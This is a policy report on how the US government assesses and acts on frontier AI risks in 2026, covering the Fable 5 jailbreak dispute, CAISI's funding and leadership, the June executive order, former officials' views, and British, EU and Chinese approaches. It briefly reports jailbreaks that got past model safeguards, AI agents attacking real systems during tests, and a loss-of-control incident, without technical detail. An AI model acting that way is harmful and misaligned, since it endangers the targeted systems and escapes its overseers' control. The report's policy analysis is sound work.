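Dated test records from the NSA and CAISI would do the most to settle the dispute. If testers had found before 5:21 p.m. on June 12 that the jailbroken Fable 5 could do things that Opus 4.8 and Kimi K2.7 could not, the case for emergency action would be much stronger. If they had only confirmed that the technique worked, or had compared the models afterwards, the critics would be right about the process. Evidence of a Chinese group using the jailbreak would also support the government's case.

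To test the retaliation theory, investigators would need officials' messages from that week and a record of how the government treated similar jailbreaks of other companies' models. The four members of Congress who wrote to Lutnick on June 18 asked for much of the technical evidence, including the evaluations and the names of those who prepared them. They also asked whether Commerce had held every developer's models to the same standard, when officials first raised their concerns with Anthropic, and whether the company had a chance to fix the problem before the letter arrived.

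## Who decides inside the US government, and with what expertise?

The Treasury secretary heard Amazon's warning about Fable 5 by phone the same day the company's chief executive first raised it with the White House. Most people with a warning can't call a cabinet secretary. If a tester at CAISI found that an unreleased model gives novices real help in making a pathogen, the finding would have to get past several officials before the president could act on it, and any of them might disagree with it or have no time for it.

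### How a warning reaches the president

CAISI is part of NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department. The tester would normally report the finding to CAISI's director, and it would then go to the director of NIST and on to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Lutnick could take it to the White House, where several offices share responsibility for AI. Horizon, an organisation that places technical experts in federal offices, describes the main ones in its June 2026 guide, *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* The Office of the National Cyber Director reportedly led much of the drafting of Executive Order 14409. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), under Michael Kratsios, advises on technical questions. Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, took part in the high-level meetings with Anthropic about Mythos.

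A finding about AI risk can stall inside the agency that made it. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, reports that policymakers get few briefings on frontier AI because the government has too few experts to give them. The briefings they do get tend to leave out awkward details.

A warning about a model can also be delayed while it waits for the commerce secretary's attention. In May 2025, news reports said that Secretary Lutnick was personally approving every Commerce contract worth more than $100,000, and that over 200 contracts at the government's weather and ocean agency were waiting for his approval. A warning about a model is more urgent than a routine purchase, but someone still has to recognize the urgency.

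Findings about hacking go to the NSA director, but the June order names nobody to receive findings about biology.

The White House has tried to shorten this route. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report by The Information that about six months earlier Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, to help manage CAISI. Under an October plan, three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to the two men. Fewer people would then handle a finding, though all of them would be close to the president's political staff.

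Amazon's phone call was faster than any of this, but it also bypassed the testers who could have compared Fable 5 with other models.

### Who is in the room

Dean Ball worked at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) for several months in 2025 and wrote most of the AI Action Plan, the administration's main AI strategy, published that July. Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, an interview he gave a few weeks after leaving, describes how policy gets made. OSTP controls no budget and can't give agencies orders. Ball had expected to need a promotion to have any influence, but found that titles didn't matter below the most senior rank. He found that influence depended on being in the meetings, and that people got into them by being useful there.

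Agencies get invited if they have a stake in an issue, which Washington calls "equities". Almost every department can claim a stake in AI, so who gets invited is partly a matter of choice. Ball says the chief of staff can look only about ten days ahead, and that senior people who need advice need it immediately. This favours an adviser who has a confident answer today over a tester who wants two weeks to check a result.

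Influence also comes from "holding the pen", or controlling the draft. Agencies ask for changes to a draft, and when their requests conflict, the person holding the pen decides. Ball held it for most of the Action Plan. He split the document into 20 to 40 separate consultations and showed each agency only the passages that concerned it. Agencies saw the whole plan at the last minute, and even then he asked them to approve only their own parts. This made leaks and delays less likely, but it left few people outside the White House able to object to the plan as a whole.

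An agency's formal approval is called clearance, and even clearance from six offices doesn't prove that any of them examined the evidence. Ball recalls having two hours to clear recommendations in memos that included none of the background he needed to judge them.

In earlier administrations the National Security Council (NSC) ran much of this work. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser, reorganised it in May 2025, and most of its AI work moved to the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). Ball thinks the change gave OSTP more power within the White House but less over the departments, because a cabinet secretary finds it harder to resist the White House when the NSC is involved. Horizon reports that the NSC's cyber staff were not central to the 2026 order.

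Cabinet secretaries have gained influence from this. Treasury had little to do with AI policy before Anthropic announced Mythos. On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called in the heads of the largest banks, and within two months his department had a leading role in the executive order. A tech industry source told Axios that it was unclear what expertise Treasury had in software flaws, which CISA and NIST usually handle. Ball's account helps explain the choice, since Bessent was already involved.

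### The order that Trump called off

On Wednesday, May 20, 2026, the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch the president sign an order on AI and cybersecurity the next afternoon. It cancelled the event about three hours before the ceremony, when some executives were already in the air. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes what happened between the invitation and the cancellation.

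David Sacks called Trump that Thursday morning. He had stepped down as the White House's AI and crypto czar in late March, according to Fortune (2026), but still advised the president. One official said Sacks called "unbeknownst to anybody" and derailed the order. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI also spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Semafor adds that the order's critics found allies at the National Economic Council and among the vice president's staff. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, supported voluntary vetting.

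Sacks reportedly passed on the industry's worries that a voluntary review could become a licensing system, that it would slow American developers, and that China would take the lead as a result. Trump gave the last of these as his own reason when he spoke to reporters. But a source told Axios that the president "just hates regulation" and that the order was something wanted by "doomers", people who expect AI to end in catastrophe. If so, Trump already agreed with Sacks. The accounts rely heavily on unnamed officials, some of whom had just lost an argument, so it's hard to say how much Sacks's call changed.

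Trump signed a revised order on June 2, without a ceremony. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) found two notable differences from the May draft. The signed order cut the government's early access to a model from a maximum of 90 days to 30, although some in the industry had wanted 14. It also requires officials to consult the commerce secretary, through the director of NIST, while the draft named only the director. The draft that Trump rejected already included the promise not to create a compulsory licence.

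The shorter window reduces the number of models the government would have to review at once. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, pointed out that developers had recently released six frontier models in three months. At that rate, the government would have about six models under review at any one time if each review took the full 90 days, and about two if each took 30. Two is a more realistic load for a small staff, though each review would have to be quicker.

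Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and former counsel to Vice President Vance, concluded that Sacks had won the battle and "lost the war when practically the same document was signed anyway." Cooksey seems right about the text. A few calls delayed the order by 12 days and cut 60 days from the review period, but they couldn't remove the worry about Mythos that had led to the order. Sacks's prediction has also proved fairly accurate. By July OpenAI was waiting for approval to launch GPT-5.6 widely, though probably more because of the June export controls than the order.

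Ball believes that government gets things done through deadlines and events where the president will speak, because nobody wants to be unprepared. The May ceremony also spurred the order's opponents, who knew exactly how long they had to act. Frazier and Rozenshtein conclude more broadly that the White House has no reliable process for settling disagreements about frontier AI, so policy depends on whom the president spoke to last. They want Congress to provide stability.

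### The camps and their reasons

By October the disagreement had two recognisable sides. Curi reports that Bessent and Wiles have worked privately to encourage some oversight, including the voluntary reviews. Bessent has been more open about his reasons, calling Mythos's abilities a "step function change", and has reportedly pressed for faster action to protect banks and other critical infrastructure. Horizon cites reporting that Wiles favoured the voluntary approach adopted in the June order.

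Sacks and Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary, are in the other group. Curi describes them as wary of anything that might slow model development, and of regulation that would protect the leading companies from competition. The second concern is serious, because a leading developer may welcome rules that a start-up can't afford to follow.

Officials do not always act as these labels suggest. Sacks opposed a voluntary review in May and defended compulsory export controls on Anthropic in June. Michael wrote the memo behind the Pentagon's decision to label the same company a supply-chain risk. Both men seem more comfortable with strong action against one company than with mild rules for all of them. Part of the appeal is presumably that such action creates no permanent regulator, but developers can't plan around it. On the day Trump signed the order, Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato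 Institute warned that the NSA director's broad discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies such as Anthropic (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models ten days later, using a different law.

Trump's supporters are also divided. Days before the cancelled signing, his former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies asked him to make testing of advanced models mandatory. On June 2, the White House took a public position closer to Sacks's, saying it was not overseeing all new models, because that would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation."

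### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4 Trump announced a task force to bring this work together, CBS News reported in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. Its vice chairs are Michael; Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office; and Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in 2025. The Justice Department has a separate unit with almost the same name, the Super Intelligence Task Force, which is meant to stop "bad actors at home or abroad" from manipulating the technology, according to Bonk's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

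The leaders have divided the work. Clayton was to run a working group on the White House Accord with Cairncross, who has since left. Michael is building the system for companies to report incidents. Kupor is collecting views from the energy, manufacturing, security and financial industries. He told Curi that responsibility for AI regulation might be split among several agencies, but that it was too early to know what the group would recommend.

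The task force has 120 days to analyse and report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*. It adopted its charter on October 15, so the period ends around February 12, 2027. At the same meeting, it commissioned a separate risk report from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, lists that report's three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and research with both peaceful and harmful uses; and "model control and accountability".

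The council is a questionable choice to write the report. As of June, Sacks was its co-chair, and its members included the investor Marc Andreessen and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia. They know the industry extremely well, but they also have a good deal to lose if the report finds that AI companies need stricter control, so it matters whether the report cites test results that others can verify.

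The task force's latest output came from a December 3 meeting between Clayton, all three vice chairs, Kratsios and the six companies that had signed the Accord. The meeting produced the deadlines for safety teams and auditors, along with a rare public judgement about a specific danger. Officials and companies restated the government's view that recent AI discoveries in cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat," according to a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Encryption protects bank payments and military messages, so the judgement matters a great deal if it is right. The wording still allows for a threat that is narrow or a few years away, and the report gives no evidence that an outsider could use to assess the judgement.

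### CAISI's money and its missing director

All of these officials rely on others to tell them what the models can do. IFP estimates CAISI's funding for fiscal year 2026 at about $15 million. Congress appropriated $10 million, and the rest is one year's share of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. IFP also calculated the cost of carrying out all of CAISI's tasks under the AI Action Plan.

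| Level of funding | Amount a year | What it would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Current, 2026 | About $15 million | Part of CAISI's assigned work |
| IFP's "limited" version | $26 million | Basic evaluations and standards, with little capacity to work with industry or allies |
| President's request for 2027 | $27 million | Faster testing of frontier systems, more work on Chinese models, and assessments of AI progress |
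| IFP's "equipped" version | $84 million | Every task in the Action Plan |

About $52 million of the $84 million would pay for recruiting AI experts, designing tests and standards, running the tests, and sharing the results. The remaining $32 million would pay for support staff, overhead, contractors and computing. IFP assumes that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including a salary of $195,200. At that rate, the $16 million expansion in the president's request could pay for about 45 technical staff if CAISI spent it on nothing else.

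IFP wants CAISI to grow, and its cost estimate is rough. The estimate uses one salary for everyone, which overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior researchers whom AI companies also want to hire. IFP also calculates that the US would need to spend $850 million a year to match Britain as a share of government spending. This is its most striking comparison but also its weakest, because testing a model doesn't cost more in a country with a bigger budget. Still, even the limited version of IFP's proposal would cost $11 million more than CAISI has. The administration had already accepted that CAISI needed more money when it prepared its own request, before Mythos appeared.

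In June the House Science Committee advanced a bill that would put CAISI into law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A permanent legal basis would make CAISI harder to abolish or rename. Congress would still have to appropriate the funds separately.

CAISI has had even more trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, then replaced him while he was still completing the paperwork to start. A department official thanked him and said the department had decided to go in another direction (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). MeriTalk cites a Washington Post report that Burns had to go because the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. If the Post is right, CAISI has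 a serious recruiting problem, since a handful of companies employ most of the people who understand frontier models.

His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science and then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a research nonprofit. Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026) reported that he resigned on July 20 after three months. Quartz (2026) found no public reason for his departure. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head, and the Commerce Department promised a permanent director within weeks. In November, ABC News reported that CAISI still didn't have one. Until someone fills the post, Raman holds both of the first two positions that would receive a tester's warning, while also running the rest of NIST.

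### Is the government losing its expertise?

Critics believe the government is losing the expertise it needs to manage AI risks. Federal News Network's October commentary *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) called for the government to start rebuilding that expertise immediately. CISA had lost about a third of its staff in the year to June and was on its third acting director. It still had no access to Mythos weeks after Anthropic gave the model to selected companies. The Office of the National Cyber Director, with only a few dozen employees, had also recently lost some of its AI staff.

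CAISI's small part in the June order added to the suspicion. While the White House was working on the order, officials had told CAISI to take down an announcement of new testing agreements, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. OpenAI and others argued that a civilian agency, not the NSA, should run the evaluations. Ilona Cohen, a former Obama administration lawyer who now works for the security company HackerOne, said people would ask whether the centre's role was "being reduced or simply redefined".

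White House spokeswoman Liz Huston called the president's AI agenda "a whole-of-government effort, with numerous agencies contributing to its success". In 2025, Kratsios had similarly named the Energy Department, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies as places that could assess the risks of AI and weapons of mass destruction. The June order also directed the personnel office to recruit more cybersecurity specialists through Tech Force, which brings technologists into government for limited terms. A companion memorandum created a reserve of vetted outside experts whom agencies can call on.

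Ball's further defence is that small teams can work better. He had heard that OSTP employed about 150 people under President Biden. It had 25 or 30 when he left, and he argues that it got considerably more done, partly because a larger staff would have spent its time fighting over who did what. He may well be right about writing a strategy, but he told Statecraft that carrying one out is harder and takes more people, and he expected OSTP to have to grow.

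The government's expertise is strongest in hacking and nuclear weapons, where CAISI could never afford to match the specialists at the NSA and the Energy Department's laboratories. The government is weaker at combining what its agencies know. An NSA analyst may know which networks a model could break into, and a scientist at a weapons laboratory may know which of its answers about biology are dangerous, but somebody has to compare the two risks and explain the result to a chief of staff who is thinking about the next ten days. The AI Action Plan gave much of that work to CAISI. Temporary technologists and a reserve of outside experts can help in an emergency, but they are less likely to have tested the previous model and to notice what has changed.

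## What do former officials say they learned?

When Ben Buchanan joined the White House in 2021, he imagined that someone, perhaps the president, made a decision and it was then carried out. In a late 2025 ChinaTalk interview, *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, he recalls making a point in a meeting and a colleague replying that Buchanan had worked out the theory, but this was practice.

Former officials can explain why the government acted when it did, which documents often leave out. But they have their own records to defend and secrets to keep, and some now work for or advise AI companies.

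| Former official | Government post | Main work on AI | Since leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben Buchanan | White House, 2021–2025, finally as special adviser for AI | Chip export controls; the 2023 executive order; a 2024 national security memorandum | Professor at Johns Hopkins; advises Anthropic and other companies |
| Jake Sullivan | National security adviser, 2021–2025 | Backed the chip controls; opened talks with China on AI risk | Professor at Harvard |
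| Tantum Collins | White House science office, then National Security Council, 2023–2025 | AI and national security | Chief executive of an AI research start-up |
| Dean Ball | White House science office, 2025 | Lead writer of the AI Action Plan | Think-tank fellow; at OpenAI since July 2026 |

### What they would do differently

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Buchanan was one of a small group that pushed for this, because he believed computing power would determine who led in AI. He still thinks the policy was right, but he would have made it stricter sooner. He would have started with the measure of chip performance that the administration adopted only in 2023, and restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, about two years earlier than it did.

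He also thinks the administration could have banned exports of chipmaking equipment outright, using a rule that covers foreign goods that depend on American technology. Instead it negotiated with the Netherlands and Japan. His interviewer pointed out that equipment exports doubled after the controls began.

Buchanan sounded more satisfied while he was in office. In CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), the transcript of a December event, he named the allies' cooperation as the part of the controls his team would be proudest of. He has been franker since, but all his regrets are that the government didn't do more of what he wanted. They are therefore weak evidence on whether the controls had drawbacks that he underestimated.

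Buchanan thinks the best argument against the chip controls is one he never heard at the time: that the government could not enforce them. A banned company can buy through a subsidiary, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which has to catch it, is short of money. Buchanan rejects the argument but would have strengthened enforcement. The bureau also restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, and model weights are much easier to smuggle than chips.

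In *The AI Grand Bargain*, Buchanan and Collins (2025) argue that the government can help only industries it understands deeply, and that AI is not yet one of them. They propose that the government help AI companies get electricity, foreign talent and protection from spies, including intelligence about foreign hacking attempts and help with vetting foreign staff. In return, the companies would help officials understand and use their models, and those that do national security work would have to meet strict security standards. Collins spent five years at Google DeepMind before he joined the government, according to Penguin Random House's *Tantum Collins*.

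The Biden administration's attempt to build AI expertise came late. Biden signed the memorandum on AI and national security in October 2024, and Buchanan notes that the people behind it had left by the following January. He estimates that the administration hired more than a thousand people in 2023 and 2024 to strengthen the government's work on AI. He and Collins write that many of the experts among them have since lost their jobs or resigned.

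For almost all of Buchanan's time in the White House, staff could not use tools like ChatGPT on government computers, even unclassified ones. Sullivan used such tools much less in office than he does now. The officials who made AI policy therefore had little everyday experience with the technology they were regulating.

By 2025 some officials had begun using AI in their work. Ball told Robert Wiblin, a podcast host, that while drafting the Action Plan he had asked AI models to list every legal power he could use on a given issue. He also said that young officials routinely use AI through their personal accounts, partly because public-records laws might expose what they ask. Using personal accounts gets around a slow bureaucracy, but it sends policy questions to a private company and leaves the government without a record of them.

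Government testers' lessons are mostly about timing. Taylor wants testing to start during development, and UK AISI regrets how slowly it reconsidered its agents' internet access. Buchanan's experience suggests why companies give testers access. He recalls company employees saying they knew little about how AI and biology interact and were grateful for help from the Energy and Defense departments.

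### Sullivan's four categories

In August 2025, on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Sullivan sorted the effects of AI into four groups, each with risks and opportunities.

| Category | Risks | Opportunities |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Cyber and biological attacks by non-state groups; new weapons in the hands of rival states | Stronger American defence |
| Economics | Job losses; wealth and power in few hands | Higher productivity; progress on energy, climate and health |
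| Society | Misinformation; alienation | Teachers and personalised medical care for everyone |
| Existential | Catastrophe caused by superintelligence | Extraordinary abundance |

He says officials should describe each risk and opportunity on the list concretely, then ask whether the government can reduce the risk or expand the opportunity. If it can, it should act, and otherwise it should not. This rule depends less on how large a danger is than on whether anyone knows what to do about it, so he concentrates on the first three groups and calls the fourth "too imponderable at the moment".

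The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, replied that this order of work makes sense only if there is time. If a company could set off runaway AI progress within two or three years, officials can't spend those years practising on smaller problems. Sullivan said he took that possibility seriously. He had sent colleagues a well-known scenario, *AI 2027*, and the technologists he asked disagreed about how credible it was. He answered that solving concrete problems gives the government tools and habits that it would also need in an extreme case.

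The Hugging Face attack partly supports his view, because preparations for ordinary hacking would also have helped against that failure of control. But practice on familiar problems may not be enough. In the pilot by Mengesha and colleagues, governments seemed better able to improvise in a cyber crisis than in one involving loss of control.

Sullivan also changed his mind about what his job covered. The investor Marc Andreessen told him that a national security adviser should think about getting the world to use American AI as well as about dangers, and Sullivan found this "a very fair point", Axios reported in January 2025. Andreessen called his own dealings with the administration "absolutely horrifying" and feared that officials would keep AI in the hands of a few large companies. The two men may have been describing different meetings, but either account alone would give a poor idea of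 how the administration treated the industry.

### How much risk can a government live with?

Ball puts the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80–90%, yet he is more wary of early regulation than Buchanan. He worries that rules are hard to undo once companies and agencies have organised around them. Congress might, for example, write strict rules against rogue AI that only the largest developers could follow. If the real problem turned out to be the power of those developers, the rules would have made it worse.

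He has changed his position in response to new evidence. In 2024 he opposed SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety. The next year he supported its successor, SB 53, because he was impressed by reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer.

He learned at the White House that officials rarely find a complete solution to a catastrophic risk. They look for several "95% solutions" and then decide how much of the remaining danger they can tolerate. His example is companies that make DNA to order. The government can have them check their customers and screen orders for dangerous sequences. But if they screen only sequences longer than 50 units, an attacker can order 49-unit pieces from several companies and join them together. Intelligence agencies might still notice the attacker, and disease surveillance might catch an outbreak early.

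If three such layers each independently stopped 95% of attempts, only one attempt in 8,000 would get through all of them. Real layers are not independent. Someone skilled enough to split an order and reassemble the DNA is probably also better than average at deceiving a customer check, so more attempts would get through. Ball accepts some failures because he thinks ensuring that nobody can ever misuse an open-weight model would require massive government intrusion into private life.

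### What Ball and Buchanan agree on

On May 4, 2026, a month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Ball and Buchanan, who had worked for opposing presidents, published *This Is What Should Unite the Right and the Left on A.I* (2026) in The New York Times. They begin with their shared beliefs that AI already poses immediate risks to national security, that it will keep improving and help researchers design its successors, and that a "distracted and sclerotic" government has no strong plan for this.

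Their main example is Mythos, which had found thousands of critical flaws in widely used software. In the wrong hands, they argue, it could be turned against power grids, hospitals and banks. They also point to models that outperform virologists. AI Law Wiki (2026) lists the two main steps they propose:

- The government should tighten export controls on advanced AI chips.
- Congress should require audits of AI developers' safety claims and processes. Independent expert bodies would carry them out, under government oversight.

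The first step slows rivals, and the second deals with dangers from American models. Buchanan has said elsewhere that a lead over China only gives the United States time, and is worth nothing if that time is wasted. The audits can be seen as one way to use it.

An audit of this kind would cover a company's safeguards and internal procedures as well as its model's test scores. If a company claimed that its filters block 99% of requests for help with a pathogen, an auditor would try to get past the filters to check the figure. The auditor would also ask whether staff had finished the planned tests before launch and who could overrule them. Unlike the audits in the White House Accord, this audit would be compulsory and under government oversight, but it would not by itself stop a release.

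Former officials agreed more easily on chips. Buchanan says that the Action Plan already called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment, but that the Trump administration had not introduced them. David Feith, a former senior director for technology at the National Security Council, also stressed the importance of export controls in his June testimony to the Senate, *AI and the American Dream* (2026).

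Ball's support for compulsory audits is more surprising, though it fits his earlier work. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the law should cover large AI developers instead of particular models or uses, and auditing a company's processes is a way to regulate the developer. Ball also disliked the emerging alternative. According to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, he described the White House's control over access to Mythos as informal, improvised licensing.

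The sharpest criticism of the proposal came from The Dossier's *The Federal AI Moat*, which argues that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can easily afford the fixed costs of audits but a start-up with seven engineers cannot. It also questions who would do the audits, since most people with the right skills work for the companies or for groups the companies fund. Finally, it objects that the op-ed's main evidence was an Anthropic product and that Buchanan advises Anthropic.

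A fairly simple answer to the cost problem is to audit only the largest developers, as Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach would allow. The shortage of auditors is harder to fix, and CAISI's trouble finding a director suggests that the shortage is real. The conflict of interest also deserves attention, but the op-ed disclosed it, and UK AISI had tested Mythos Preview's hacking skills itself. The Dossier goes too far in calling the op-ed "a corporate memo from Anthropic", and Ball joined Anthropic's main rival two months later.

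### Where they still differ

The op-ed acknowledges that its authors "disagree on plenty". Their interviews from late 2025 show some of these disagreements, although Ball's views in particular may have changed since.

Buchanan still defends the 2023 order that made developers report their safety tests. He says one chief executive estimated the work at about one employee-day a year. Ball expects training-compute thresholds like the one in that order to become less useful over time. They also disagree about when to act. Buchanan believes the government's core job is to manage unlikely disasters that nobody else has a reason to prevent, and he was willing to require reports before any disaster had happened. Ball agrees that this is the government's core job but thinks a democratic government should mostly react to problems once it is clear what they are.

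They disagree most about how the state should change. Buchanan wants the intelligence agencies to change as much as they did in the early Cold War, when the United States built new agencies around spy satellites. Ball hopes that AI will eventually do most of the government's technical work and leave the political choices to a much smaller state, closer to that of the eighteenth century. Both could support an audit law this year and still disagree about how many officials should run it.

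### How their forecasts turned out

Sullivan warned in January 2025 that the next few years would decide whether AI led to catastrophe. He feared the spread of lethal weapons, mass job losses and "an avalanche of misinformation". He gave no dates or probabilities, so it is hard to judge whether he was right. Most specifically, he said the government would need a new kind of relationship with AI companies. By late 2026 it had one, made up of voluntary reviews, an accord and the threat of export controls, though nobody had designed it as a whole.

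Buchanan gave a more precise forecast. He said in The Ezra Klein Show's *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (March 2025) that extraordinarily capable systems would arrive in the next couple of years, "quite likely during Donald Trump's presidency". He disliked the term artificial general intelligence, which usually means a system that can do almost any mental task a person can. He expected something like that within four years, though not quite that. The forecast period runs until January 2029, and the forecast has held up well so far. Thirteen months after he made it, Mythos Preview completed UK AISI's simulated attack on a company network.

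If anything, he underestimated how quickly AI would improve at hacking. In late 2025 he said that AI was starting to help find software flaws but that there was "a long way to go", and Mythos Preview appeared within months. But he had been right in March that old systems, such as those in power networks, would be especially exposed while defenders caught up.

Buchanan's political forecast looked less accurate at first. In December 2024 he predicted "far more continuity than not" under Trump, who then revoked the 2023 executive order on his first day back in office. But Trump kept the testing centre under another name, and his June 2026 early-access scheme is close to what Buchanan had hoped would survive.

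Sullivan's view of Congress has held up better. He said in August 2025 that it tends to act on complex subjects only after real harm, as it did after the September 11 attacks. The Fable shutdown prompted one member, Josh Gottheimer, to prepare a bill on mandatory testing, according to Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?*, but Congress has still not passed a law on frontier models. Sullivan also mentioned White House opposition to new rules, which may explain the lack of a law as much as the lack of a disaster does.

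These forecasts seem to have relied little on secret information. Buchanan traces his view to a public 2020 paper on scaling laws, which showed that AI improved predictably with more computing power, and to the release of GPT-3 that year. Inside knowledge matters more when officials describe foreign threats. Sullivan says China has planted malicious software in American infrastructure, but that he can't say much about it, so the public has to take part of his case on trust.

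Insiders' accounts also help explain why governments acted. The formal case for the 2022 chip controls rested on nuclear weapons and code-breaking. Buchanan insists that all of it was true, but says he and his colleagues were also thinking about powerful AI. Axios reported that Biden's senior officials talked publicly about ethics and jobs but said privately that beating China came before everything else. An order's legal grounds may therefore be only some of the reasons for it, and the same may be true of the June 2026 letter to Anthropic.

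### Between government and the companies

On June 18, 2026, six days after that letter, Ball announced that he was joining OpenAI. In *That Untravell'd World*, Ball (2026) describes his new team, Strategic Futures, as a small group that will shape the company's policy on frontier AI. According to the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, the team reports to OpenAI's chief strategy officer and covers legislative proposals and the company's internal governance. Ball remains a fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation and still writes his newsletter.

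Dean Ball's think tank welcomed his move to OpenAI as good for American leadership in *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026). The public benefits if someone who has had to weigh national risks can now influence how a laboratory governs itself. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) stresses that the company gains an ally who knows how government works. The Next Web's *Ahead of its IPO, OpenAI hires Trump's AI-policy architect* (2026) observes that OpenAI was recruiting "for the rules as hard as for the research" before selling shares to the public. With Ball on its staff, OpenAI can probably anticipate officials' objections better than a smaller rival can.

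The timing of such ties affects how much to trust what a former official says. When Buchanan made his forecast in March 2025, Ezra Klein introduced him as having no connection to an AI laboratory, so his later work for Anthropic is unlikely to explain the forecast. He expressed support for audits after he had begun advising the company. Ball called for the same audits about six weeks before he announced his new job, and it is unclear when his talks with OpenAI began. Former officials who comment on AI policy could resolve such doubts by disclosing the dates of these arrangements as well as the companies' names.

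Officials in Britain have made similar moves. Caroline Bellamy, formerly the Ministry of Defence's chief data and AI officer, became an executive director at Strider Technologies in April 2026, according to BriefGlance's *Ex-MoD AI Chief Joins Strider to Bolster Economic Defense Tech* (2026). Strider helps governments and companies counter economic threats from foreign states, so Britain may end up paying for expertise it used to have in-house.

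People also move from industry into government, and testing institutes depend on them. Buchanan said in 2024 that OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to share unreleased models partly because the US institute had hired experts such as Paul Christiano, who helped invent some of the basic techniques of modern AI. An institute that refused to hire from the industry would avoid some conflicts of interest, but the companies' engineers would respect few of its staff. The Commerce Department took a step towards refusing such hires when it dropped Collin Burns, formerly of Anthropic, as head of CAISI. Officials could instead have kept him out of decisions about Anthropic, although that would have been awkward because the centre mainly tests models from a handful of companies.

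## How do Britain, the European Union and China decide?

UK AISI had more than 100 technical specialists while the Commerce Department was failing to fill CAISI's top job, but the British institute could not order a company to do anything. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to make a developer withdraw a model from the European market, but it may have too few people to judge when it should. In China, chatbots and similar services must pass a security assessment before the public can use them, though the tests mostly check for forbidden content.

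| | Britain | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses? | UK AISI, working with the security agencies | The developer; the Commission's AI Office can check | The company offering the service; internet regulators review its results |
| What triggers action? | Officials' judgement, with no legal threshold | More than 10²⁵ training operations, or a Commission decision | Offering the Chinese public a service that could influence opinion |
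| What can officials order? | Nothing specific to frontier models yet | Information, access for testing, repairs, and restriction or recall | Corrections, and suspension of the service |
| What have they done? | Tested models before release, advised likely targets, drafted new powers | Began enforcing the rules in August 2026 | Registered hundreds of services; published guidance on loss of control |

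### Britain: early access without legal powers

UK AISI's findings reach decision-makers by several routes. The institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, and with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. According to a statement on its renaming, published by UK Parliament, it also gained a team on criminal misuse that works with the Home Office. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, has a seat at the cabinet table, as he said in an October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). An AI taskforce under Lord Vallance reports directly to the prime minister. The institute can also write directly to the prime minister. It sent Andy Burnham a letter on November 29, which his office published the next day (AI Security Institute, 2026).

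Ministers' power to act on a finding is more limited. In a House of Lords exchange recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a peer said that UK AISI had found ways around the safeguards of Fable 5 and Mythos before their launch, some of which could yield instructions for making dangerous substances. The peer complained that Anthropic had released the model anyway. The minister confirmed that the institute had tested both models and said it had worked with the NCSC to advise companies and regulators. The government could therefore warn the likely victims of an attack, but it had no legal power to delay the launch.

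The British government responded in much the same way to the summer's incidents, in which AI agents attacked real systems during tests. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament that existing security practices and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented them. This seems to favour guidance over law, although he also said that every organisation affected had met its own country's cyber security standards, which means potential victims can't rely on compliance to protect them. The government has committed £115 million to two programmes, one on AI and biosecurity and the other on responding to incidents involving AI agents.

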